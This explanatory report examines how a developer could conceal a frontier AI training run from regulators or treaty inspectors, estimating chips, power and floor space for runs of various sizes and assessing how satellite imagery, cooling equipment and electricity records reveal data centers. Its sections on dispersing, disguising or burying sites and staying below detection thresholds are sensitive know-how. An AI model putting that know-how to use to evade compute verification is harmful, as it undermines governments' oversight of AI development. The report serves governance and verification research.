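# Hiding a frontier AI training run: dispersal, disguise and the limits of outside detection

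## What counts as a hidden training run, and who is looking

A covert training run is one that an AI developer conceals from a government or other body that is entitled to know about it or is looking for it. The subject grew out of proposals to govern AI through computing power. Training the largest models takes enormous amounts of computation, which requires specialized chips, buildings and electricity. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed rules that apply when a developer uses more than a set amount of computation. These rules work only if someone would notice a developer breaking them.

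### Training runs, chips and clusters

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Software repeatedly compares the model's outputs with a very large body of data and adjusts the weights slightly. A training run is all of this computation for one model, and analysts measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the European Union's definition, "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers"; for most purposes one FLOP is one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures how much is done per second.

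AI chips are processors that perform many of these operations at once. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" by their computing rate. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take a single H100 about 320 years at full speed. Real runs take more chip time because utilization, the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into useful work, is always below 100%.

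Developers therefore connect thousands of chips into a cluster, and so far they have preferred to keep the cluster in one place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives three reasons. The chips exchange data constantly, over links that carry 400 gigabits a second or more in a modern data center. Sharing memory among chips makes a run more resilient to broken hardware, so engineers need to save its state less often. One repair crew can also look after the whole cluster. Repairs are a large part of the work. Meta logged 419 hardware failures over 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B, a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, on 16,384 H100s.

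Chip supply is also concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reports that TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board argues for governing AI through computing power because outsiders can see large clusters, count chips and withhold them, but can do none of this with data or algorithms, which anyone can copy.

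It is uncertain how long this will hold for the clusters. Developers put their chips in one place because it is efficient, but newer training methods let separate sites work alone for long stretches and exchange only small updates. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make the worst-case assumption that training across many data centers will be only slightly less efficient. On that assumption, rules would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

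### The rules that give someone a reason to hide

Rahman collects most of the thresholds for training run size that governments have enacted or researchers have proposed. The lowest is one hundredth of the highest.

| Rule | Size of run | Other trigger | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Enacted September 2025 |
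| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second | Revoked January 2025 |
| Treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for fine-tuning); monitoring from 10^22 | Registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal only |

Neither of the two rules that are still law forbids training runs, whatever their size. In Europe, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". This classes it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and its developer must carry out safety evaluations and adversarial testing. The threshold is unchanged in the text as of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes in *Article 51*; the Commission can also place a smaller model in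 the class by its own decision. The article took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. A developer may contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not justify it, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*.

The EU AI Act covers only models that a company places on the EU market, and excludes models used for research or prototyping before then, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This gap matters more for secrecy than the Act's compute threshold does. A developer who trains a model above 10^25 FLOP and keeps it in-house has little to hide from EU regulators, because the duties have not yet begun.

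California's law covers more of what happens inside the company. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run, and a person becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as they start a run of the required size. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of such models. But the law doesn't require anyone to announce a run when it begins. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company big enough to face it. Legislators seem to have anticipated the detection problem, because from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether parties other than the developer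 can verify who falls under them.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closer to requiring developers to report the run itself. They had to tell the federal government about training runs above the threshold, and section 4.2(b) also covered possession of very large clusters. The order also directed the Secretary of Commerce to set out how foreign resellers of American cloud computing should verify their foreign customers, including records of names, payment sources and internet addresses (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

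The order's cluster line of 10^20 operations a second equals about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, more than 6,000 times MIRI's registration line. Llama 3.1-405B used 38 times the compute at which MIRI would ban a training run, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, used more than three times that threshold. A state that accepted the treaty would give up training models of a kind that companies had already published. MIRI chose the 16-chip registration line to make it hard to assemble a large run from small clusters, although Rahman, who works at MIRI, concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could still do it.

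No binding international limit on the size of training runs appears to exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says computer scientists are discussing a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large run. Rahman lists the American order, the EU Act and the Californian law as enacted measures, and treats the treaty as a proposal. The EU Act binds many states, but runs above its threshold trigger duties and remain legal. Harack and colleagues doubt that states could do much with a limit signed now, because they judge that rules on data-center computation cannot be verified with today's arrangements. They think such rules could be verified after about five years of serious effort.

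The incentives to hide a run are therefore modest today. A company might want to avoid the cost and publicity of disclosure, or a state might want to keep a military program from a rival. A ban would create a much stronger incentive, and most published work on covert runs assumes a ban is in place.

### Who is looking

Independent researchers have the least authority, since they cannot demand documents or enter sites, but they can still see a good deal. Commercial satellites resolve objects smaller than a meter, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect such images to reveal specialized cooling units and movements of computing equipment. They cite a nuclear precedent in which the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial images to identify new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.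 Rahman thinks frontier-scale data centers are too big and use too much power to hide from this kind of scrutiny.

A domestic regulator can do both, within the limits of the law. California can penalize a large developer for a false statement about its risk management, and it protects certain employees who report violations. Governments also hold customs data and receive reports of suspicious transactions from banks, which could expose purchases of AI hardware too large for a buyer's known facilities. But a regulator who relies on declarations has no particular reason to look for a developer that never files one.

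Foreign intelligence services often have the strongest reason to look for a hidden training run, but they have no authority to demand information about it. Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites and other sensors, which work without the observed state's consent. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to informants, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. For example, an analyst who knew how much electricity a data center draws could estimate its computing rate, although they caution that coarse readings may catch only large violations. Harack and colleagues think states can use such one-sided methods to learn roughly what another state is doing, such as how much it invests in chips and power plants, but they argue that other states can't reliably get detailed knowledge of what the chips compute.

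Treaty inspectors would see the most, but none yet exist for AI. Wasil and colleagues suggest that they could match the serial numbers of chips against a declared inventory, read logs of the chips' activity, and examine the records of training runs. They could also visit suspected sites at short notice, as in the challenge inspections of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues list hidden hardware and doctored logs as ways to defeat a data-center inspection. A more basic limit is that inspectors must know where a site is before they can visit it.

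*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Verifiers would have to account for how known AI data centers are used, and separately establish that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The paper relies on safeguards in and around the chips and on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, with satellite images as a supplement. It covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, whereas a violation of MIRI's treaty could begin with 17 chips.

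### A site, its chips and its work

Reports about suspicious facilities often conflate three findings that need different evidence: that a site exists, that it holds AI chips, and that those chips are being used for a prohibited run.

Satellite images of a new windowless hall beside a substation can show that a building has a large power supply. To conclude that it holds AI chips, an analyst has to rule out an ordinary cloud data center or an industrial plant, using further evidence such as a cooling system of the right type and capacity, a delivery of servers, a customs record or information from a contractor. Even then, the chips may be running a chatbot or a weather model rather than training a frontier model. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that national technical means are weak at identifying software-level violations. They think even inspectors inside the building would probably need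 chips that keep activity logs to recognize an unauthorized run.

Dispersing a training run makes a violation even harder to prove. Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one small node of a distributed run may be unable to prove that it belongs to anything larger. The European and Californian thresholds apply to the total computation behind a model, so proving a violation could mean adding up work from several places, perhaps over months, and showing that all of it went into the same model.

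How much an analyst must prove depends on the rule. Under MIRI's proposal, an unregistered cluster above the threshold would be a violation whatever it was computing. The revoked executive order similarly made possession of a large enough cluster reportable. Under the EU Act or SB 53, an analyst who finds a hall full of undeclared H100s has not shown a violation until someone links the chips to a model. A treaty drafter who expects poor access to other states' computers has good reason to regulate hardware, though this means registering many harmless machines.

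Every method of observation has a detection threshold, a size of site or run below which it is unlikely to detect anything. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence against sites well above that size, but it provides almost no evidence about smaller ones.

### Disperse, disguise, bury

A developer can try to hide a training run in three broad ways. It can disperse the run among many sites, each small enough to escape notice or registration. It can disguise the run by putting the chips where people already expect heavy electricity use, such as a commercial cloud region or a factory. Or it can bury the site underground, out of reach of cameras. Wasil and colleagues mention all three, including data centers disguised as power plants and cooling systems that release heat into a large body of water.

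The strategies obstruct different parts of an investigation. Burial makes the site harder to find. Disguise leaves the site visible but hides the chips or, in a cloud data center where chips are expected, only the run. Dispersal makes each site harder to notice and also makes it harder to prove that any one of them is part of a prohibited run.

An analyst would do well to start by estimating how many chips and how much power the suspected run needs, and how small a site outside observers can detect. Dispersal is the first hiding strategy to assess because it determines the size of each piece. If the developer can split the run into pieces below the detection threshold at an acceptable cost, it doesn't need to disguise or bury them. If it can't, the analyst should ask whether an existing facility could absorb pieces of the size that remains. A country has a limited number of large electricity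 users, so the analyst can list the candidates. Burial comes last because it makes sense mainly for a site too large to disperse or disguise, and the developer has to dig, power and cool the site first. For all three strategies, the analyst should also ask whether the chips would be missed, because a registry that tracks chips from the factory does not depend on finding the building.

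## How many chips and how much power a frontier run needs

An analyst can estimate the size of a suspected run by converting its total computation, in FLOP, into a number of chips, and the chips into megawatts, heat and floor space. Each step depends on assumptions about the hardware and how well the developer uses it. A developer who wants a small site will choose hardware and run it in ways that reduce these requirements.

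### From FLOP to chips

One division gives the number of chips:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training)

The useful work one chip does during a run is its peak rate multiplied by its utilization and the length of the run. An H100 has a peak rate of 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, the number format that developers used for most recent models. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, reports in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) that training runs typically reach 30–40% utilization. At 35% utilization, one H100 does about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 33,000 of them.

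Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Rahman lists the rack at 162 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit precision, or 2.25 × 10^15 per chip. The same run needs about 14,700 of these chips, or just over 200 racks.

### From chips to power, heat and floor space

Site power is the number of chips multiplied by the watts each one needs, including its share of the building's other loads. An H100 is rated at 700 W. EPRI estimates that networking, cooling and other equipment inside the server roughly double that, and that the building's own cooling and other loads add another 10–30%, which gives 1,540 to 1,820 W per chip. EPRI uses a round 1,500 W, which also fits xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where 100,000 H100s had a peak capacity of 150 MW.

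At 1,500 W each, 33,000 H100s need about 50 MW of capacity. Actual power use would usually be lower, perhaps 45 MW, because data centers seldom draw their full capacity around the clock.

In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the nonprofit AI research institute Epoch AI allots 10 GW to about 51,000 GB200 racks. That works out to 196 kW per rack, or 2,700 W per chip.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, so a 50 MW site must also get rid of about 50 MW of heat throughout the run. Floor area is less certain because it depends on how tightly the developer packs the racks. The table below assumes 32 H100s per rack and a rough planning allowance of three square meters per rack, including its share of the aisles. It leaves out transformers, chillers and generators, which often take up more ground than the racks.

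| Run (100 days, 35% utilization, 16-bit) | Chip | Number of chips | Power, and heat | Floor for racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | H100 | 3,300 | 5 MW | 300 m² |
| 10^25 FLOP | GB200 | 1,500 | 4 MW | 60 m² |
| 10^26 FLOP | H100 | 33,000 | 50 MW | 3,100 m² |
| 10^26 FLOP | GB200 | 14,700 | 40 MW | 600 m² |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | H100 | 167,000 | 250 MW | 15,700 m² |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | GB200 | 73,500 | 200 MW | 3,100 m² |

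The newer chips reduce the floor space a run needs much more than the power it needs, partly because Epoch's 196 kW per rack is a generous allowance for planning a whole site. EPRI calculates that the B200, a chip of the same generation, does 62% more computation per watt than the H100, and assumes it draws close to 2,000 W including overheads. On that assumption, the 10^26 run would need about 29 MW.

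Judging by two published runs, the formula seems accurate to within about 30% for developers who use their chips well. EPRI puts Grok 3, which xAI trained at Colossus, at roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP over about 120 days. The formula gives 111,000 H100s and 167 MW for that run, which actually used at least 100,000 chips and 150 MW. For Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, the formula gives a run of 78 days. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts it at around two months, and EPRI at 90 days.

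### Precision, utilization and the age of the chips

Chips work faster on less precise numbers. In 8-bit precision an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit rate, so a run in that format could need half as many chips. DeepSeek and Nvidia have already trained models at least partly in 8-bit. EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling in practice, because coarser rounding may hurt training or lower utilization. The EU's definition of a floating-point operation doesn't specify a number of bits, so an 8-bit operation appears to count toward the legal threshold as much as a 16-bit one.

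The number of H100-equivalents a chip counts as also depends on precision. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares chips by their 8-bit rates, but uses the 16-bit rate for any chip that can't do 8-bit arithmetic. Such a chip counts for half as much as it would if all chips were compared at 16-bit precision. An analyst comparing a chip inventory with a threshold has to know which scale each uses.

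Low utilization makes the site larger. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% utilization for the main phase of training on the H800, an Nvidia chip with the H100's peak rate but weaker memory and slower links to other chips. At 15%, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 78,000 chips and 117 MW. A developer will therefore be easier to find than the table suggests if it has second-rate hardware or inexperienced engineers, or if it loses computation by splitting the run among poorly connected sites.

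Chips also become more energy-efficient each year. EPRI expects the efficiency of training hardware to rise by 33% a year on past trends, or by 52% if developers also switch to 8-bit training over the next five years. At those rates, a run of fixed size would need only a quarter to an eighth as much power after five years. The 50 MW run would then need 6 to 12 MW, so a legal threshold written in FLOP corresponds to a smaller site each year.

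### How long a run can usefully last

The length of a run has the largest effect on how many chips and how much power it needs. A run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips and half the power, but uses the same total energy. Most recent frontier runs took around 100 days. According to EPRI, the longest run a developer has disclosed for a recent large model was 180 days, for Falcon-180B.

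Competition gives developers a reason to keep runs well short of several years. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer with a fixed budget and deadline. Each day the developer waits before buying chips, it loses a day of computing, but the chips it then buys are slightly better for all the days that remain. If chips improve at a rate g per year, waiting increases the total computation done by the deadline as long as more than 1/g years remain, so a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later. The paper concludes that large runs would probably last less than 14 or 15 months.

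Better training software and a growing budget have the same effect as better chips. Rahman writes the limit as T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the three terms are the continuous growth rates of hardware, software and investment, each the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Hardware performance per dollar currently grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, software efficiency by 3 and spending on frontier training by 3.5. The logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which sum to 2.67, so T is 0.375 years, or about four and a half months.

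Epoch AI gets 8.6 months from nearly the same data, with a 90% confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2. The estimates differ because Epoch leaves out spending, on the ground that developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run already under way. An analyst looking for the smallest plausible site should prefer the longer figure, particularly since a covert buyer may receive its chips in small lots. Both limits are also economic. A developer that exceeds them falls behind its rivals but still ends up with a model, and a state that wants a particular military capability may not care about being first.

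A treaty would change the inputs. Rahman assumes that under MIRI's proposed agreement hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and investment by 3%, which gives a limit of 740 days. He took these rates from correspondence with the proposal's drafters, so the limit is a scenario, not a measurement. The more a treaty slows progress, the longer a covert run can take before newer technology overtakes it, and the smaller its site can be.

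Rahman admits that two years may be generous to the evader, since a long operation gives informants and inspectors more time to expose it. A faster operation needs more hardware and money, which are also visible. He still expects some evaders to use all the time available.

The table below shows how those changes affect a run of 10^26 FLOP. Each row keeps the first row's assumptions except for the changes it lists.

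| Assumptions | Number of chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit, 35% utilization, 100 days | 33,000 | 50 MW |
| Utilization of 15% | 78,000 | 117 MW |
| 8-bit precision, with the full doubling | 16,700 | 25 MW |
| 4.5 months | 24,400 | 37 MW |
| 8.6 months | 12,800 | 19 MW |
| 740 days | 4,500 | 7 MW |
| 740 days on GB200s in 8-bit | 1,000 | 3 MW |

The last row describes 14 racks in one room. It combines every favorable assumption, including two years without a leak, and is still about 140 times MIRI's registration line of 16 H100-equivalents. Under those assumptions, a patient developer could shrink a run to this size before splitting it up.

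### The program around the run

Before a final run, developers test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data (training material that another model writes) and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated the share of research and development computing spending that went to final runs at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed that spending in stock-market filings. They converted the estimated FLOP of each released model into dollars, using the same division as above and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs came to 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6% of about $5 billion.

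These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu caution that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the shares of FLOP would differ. Spending is probably the better measure for detection, since an idle chip still takes up space in a building.

If final runs take the same share of a program's compute as at OpenAI, a program whose final run occupies 33,000 H100s for 100 days uses about ten times that much chip time in total. Spread over a year, the program would average 95,000 H100s and more than 140 MW. At MiniMax's share, it would average about 40,000 chips and 60 MW. Each share covers everything the company released, so these figures give only a rough idea of the compute needed to develop one model.

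A covert developer might not need the whole program. Companies behind the frontier can read what the leaders publish and train on the output of the leaders' models, and Denain and Wu point out that this should leave them with less to test. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation and Z.ai's doesn't, so the evidence is thin. A developer could also run its smaller experiments openly, where the rules allow, and hide only the final run.

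A developer that skips the experiments and guesses at its training recipe might use 10^26 FLOP to train a mediocre model. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a large run. The same article reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some observers blame missing algorithmic improvements.

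Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes, takes more hardware per FLOP than ordinary training. Most of the work is inference, which means running the model, here to generate the attempts. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of only 5–20% for it in the body of their article, and 1–10% in the appendix. At 10%, 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning over 100 days would occupy 11,700 H100s, compared with 3,300 for the same amount of ordinary training.

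Newer chips reduce this burden by more than their gain in FLOP/s. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch calculates that one GB300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, can do eight times as much inference for AI agents as an H200, a chip of the H100's generation. Its advantage in 8-bit FLOP/s is far smaller. But when Epoch tested the estimate on a real model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. Inference also doesn't need one tightly connected cluster, so a developer can place it away from the main run.

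Finally, a trained model needs chips to run on. Published figures on how developers divide their computing between training and other uses differ in date and in what they count as training.

| Developer | Measure | Training and research | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, three years to about 2022 | Energy | 40% | 60% |
| Facebook, 2022 | Power capacity | 30%, of which experiments 10% | 70% |
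| OpenAI, 2024 (projected) | Spending | $4 billion, of which research $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Spending | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |

EPRI collected the first three, and the Anthropic figures come from press reports that Epoch AI compiled. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's total power. A secret model would need little inference if it served a few hundred military analysts, but a great deal if it served a whole economy.

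A frontier company has much more computing power than any one run uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The world total was then a little over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI's share would be at least 1.5 million, about nine times what a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP occupies in the first table.

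### The largest runs today

As of September 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was that of xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to a summary on Epoch AI's website. Grok 3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a smaller training run, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

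Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest training run. Epoch finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs of mid-2026 would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The hardware for such a run exists. Epoch lists a data center that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s and an electrical capacity of 1.1 GW. By the formula, it could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

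No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for the leading models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *The Epoch Brief* in November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of model capabilities, but they gave no figure for its training compute. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. That method doesn't work for a covert run, because the developer publishes neither a model nor scores, so an analyst has to estimate compute from the hardware.

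EPRI put the largest training runs at 100–150 MW in 2025 and expects them to reach 4–16 GW by 2030, though it did not model whether utilities could supply that much. A developer secretly matching the frontier in 2030 would have to hide a load of that size, while a 10^26 FLOP run would by then need roughly 10 MW.

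## The smallest site that outside observation finds

The best published evidence suggests that satellite images reliably reveal an ordinary AI data center once it draws about 10 MW, but are much less dependable below that. The evidence is thin and covers only the easiest case, a single above-ground site whose owner has not tried to conceal it. Even then, detection depends heavily on whether the analyst already has a reason to look there.

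### What grows with the power

Nobody can see the chips from outside, so analysts look for the equipment that cools and powers them. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its public database of AI data centers, lists three features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on or around the building, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

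Cooling is the most informative feature because it must grow with a site's power use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe this equipment at different scales in *How to Catch a GPU*. A 10 MW site usually has large water-cooled chillers or cooling towers, which evaporate water under a fan and pay off only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW data center can fit into 2,000 m², so its towers look too large for the building. A 1 MW site instead has air-cooled chillers, long boxes that hospitals and supermarkets also use. At 100 kW, the chips fit in a 12-meter container, and the cooling units look like ordinary air conditioners.

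The towers at a 10 MW site may be less conspicuous than this suggests. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 m wide, and estimated their combined capacity at 210 MW. That is 15 MW per fan, so a 10 MW site could manage with one fan of that size. Some larger sites have no obvious fans outside. Amazon's standard data center is one of these, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, such a building could draw tens of megawatts without visible cooling equipment, the analyst's most useful clue.

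Generators and substations become distinctive at larger sites. A big diesel generator supplies 2 or 3 MW, so a 1 MW site needs only one, as a hospital might, while a 100 MW site needs about forty. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the local utility supplied 8 MW from an existing substation next door but built a new one to deliver another 142 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In China and the Gulf, a substation may be inside a building.

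The table gives approximate sizes for each feature. Only the figure for cooling towers comes from a published source, and the others are rough estimates.

| Feature | Distinctive from about | Image resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers on a small building | 10 MW | 50 cm |
| Rows of air-cooled chillers | 20 MW | Better than 30 cm to make out the fans |
| Row of backup generators | 10–20 MW | 50 cm |
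| New substation for one customer | 20–50 MW | 50 cm |
| Large building shell | 50 MW, and only alongside other features | 10 m |
| Land clearing and groundworks | 50–100 MW | 10 m |

The last two features matter because images at 10 m resolution from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are free and frequent. Each pixel covers 100 m², so the 100 MW Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, with a footprint of 100,000 m², fills about 1,000 pixels, while a 2,000 m² building fills about 20. A Sentinel-2 image of Ajman from 14 October 2024, the day before the developer, Khazna, announced the project, showed the outline of the site and the beginnings of a road. The next spring, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but images showed that parts of the foundations were still missing.

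Once a building is finished, there is less to see. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, a page on a 133 MW site, infers that two buildings are operating, based on cars parked at the doors and the colored streaks that moving fans leave in an image.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centers

Epoch AI's database is the best public test of these methods. Epoch AI usually discovers sites through published information, such as company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, or through its own earlier research. It then examines satellite images and looks for building and air-quality permits, which often give the number of generators.

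For example, the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's researchers read that some were in Madison County. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found large new buildings, which they recognized because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Researchers sometimes also find sites in images that nobody had mentioned. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, Epoch AI's researchers found new Amazon and Microsoft sites, although a business park full of data centers is a promising place to look.

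Academic researchers also tend to start from a list. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) took known addresses and used aerial images to check that each one matched a building that could reasonably be a data center.

Once a press report or permit has identified a site, analysts can confirm it even if it is fairly small. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site with only 16 MW of IT power (power for the computing equipment alone), where the researchers could count 17 cooling units on the roof of an unfinished building. Such a lead makes much smaller sites detectable, because the analyst needs to examine only one place.

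To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, measures the fans, and looks up the likely capacity in a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products. The calculation is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Multiplying by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, gives the power of the whole facility at its peak.

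The specifications alone would allow errors of up to a factor of two, but the model's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of Epoch AI's reference values. This range somewhat understates the model's error, because the researchers tuned the model on the same values. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4, so an estimate of 10 MW would usually mean an actual IT power between 7 and 14 MW.

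Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI's researchers once estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. For Colossus, their method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

Estimating a secret site's computing rate would be harder still. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a building contains, it infers them from what the owner has bought. An analyst who doesn't know the owner has to guess which chips the site has, and newer chips do much more computation with the same power.

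Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026. By 6 November, the database covered an estimated 45% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The figure a year earlier was 15%, according to 404 Media.

The 45% figure is a poor estimate of the chance of finding a hidden site. The database prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so Epoch AI could probably find more of the remainder if it tried. But most of the owners had announced their projects or applied for permits, which a covert developer would avoid. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it misses many data centers below 100 MW, and that together they could hold a significant amount of computing power.

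### Searching a country without a tip

A blind search is much harder because almost every building an analyst examines is innocent. Even a small false-alarm rate then produces more false suspects than real ones. Suppose a country has N buildings in a size class and n of them are undeclared AI sites. If the search flags a share h of the real sites and a share f of the other buildings, then:

suspects per real site found = 1 + f × (N − n) ÷ (h × n)

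The table applies this formula to a country with ten undeclared sites in each size class. All the inputs are assumptions. The false-alarm rate is 3% for both 10 MW and 1 MW sites. The 10 MW rate matches the share of smaller American buildings that have a cooling tower, and the 1 MW rate matches the share of all American commercial buildings that have a central chiller.

| Size of site, and what counts as suspicious | Buildings | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Suspects | Suspects per real site found |
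|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, all features together | 5,000 | 95% | 1% | 59 | 6 |
| 10 MW, cooling towers | 100,000 | 90% | 3% | 3,009 | 334 |
| 10 MW, cooling towers, generators and substation | 100,000 | 70% | 0.1% | 107 | 15 |
| 1 MW, chillers | 1,000,000 | 30% | 3% | 30,003 | 10,001 |

At 100 MW, an analyst could check every suspected site in a few weeks. At 10 MW, a search for cooling towers alone produces 3,009 suspected sites. If each took half a day to rule out, one analyst would need more than six years to check them all. Requiring more features cuts the list to 107 but misses two more of the real sites. Even visiting those 107 would take inspectors about six years at New START's rate of 18 inspections a year.

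The result also depends heavily on the number of real sites. If the country had one undeclared 10 MW site instead of ten, the search for cooling towers would still produce about 3,000 suspects, and there would be a 10% chance that the site was not among them.

Analysts can shorten the list by looking only at new construction. If 2% of the 100,000 buildings went up in the past year and all ten undeclared sites were among them, the search for cooling towers would flag 69 buildings, or about eight for each real site found. But this search would miss any smaller data centers that moved into existing buildings.

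A government whose utilities cooperate can also check electricity records. Data centers draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this evidence as independent of satellite images, so combining the two should narrow the search. However, the two methods probably share some false alarms, because refrigerated warehouses and many chemical plants have both large cooling systems and steady loads.

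Software trained to recognize oil refineries in aerial images did worse in a real search than in tests. *OGNet* (2020) reports that it found every refinery in the test images, and that 75% of the images it flagged contained one. Across the United States, it flagged 1,902 places, of which manual review confirmed 114 refineries and 336 petroleum terminals. That is about 17 flagged places per refinery, or about four per real facility if the terminals count. The software also found only 108 of the 147 refineries in public databases. A data center should be harder to recognize than a refinery, since from above it is mostly a large flat roof.

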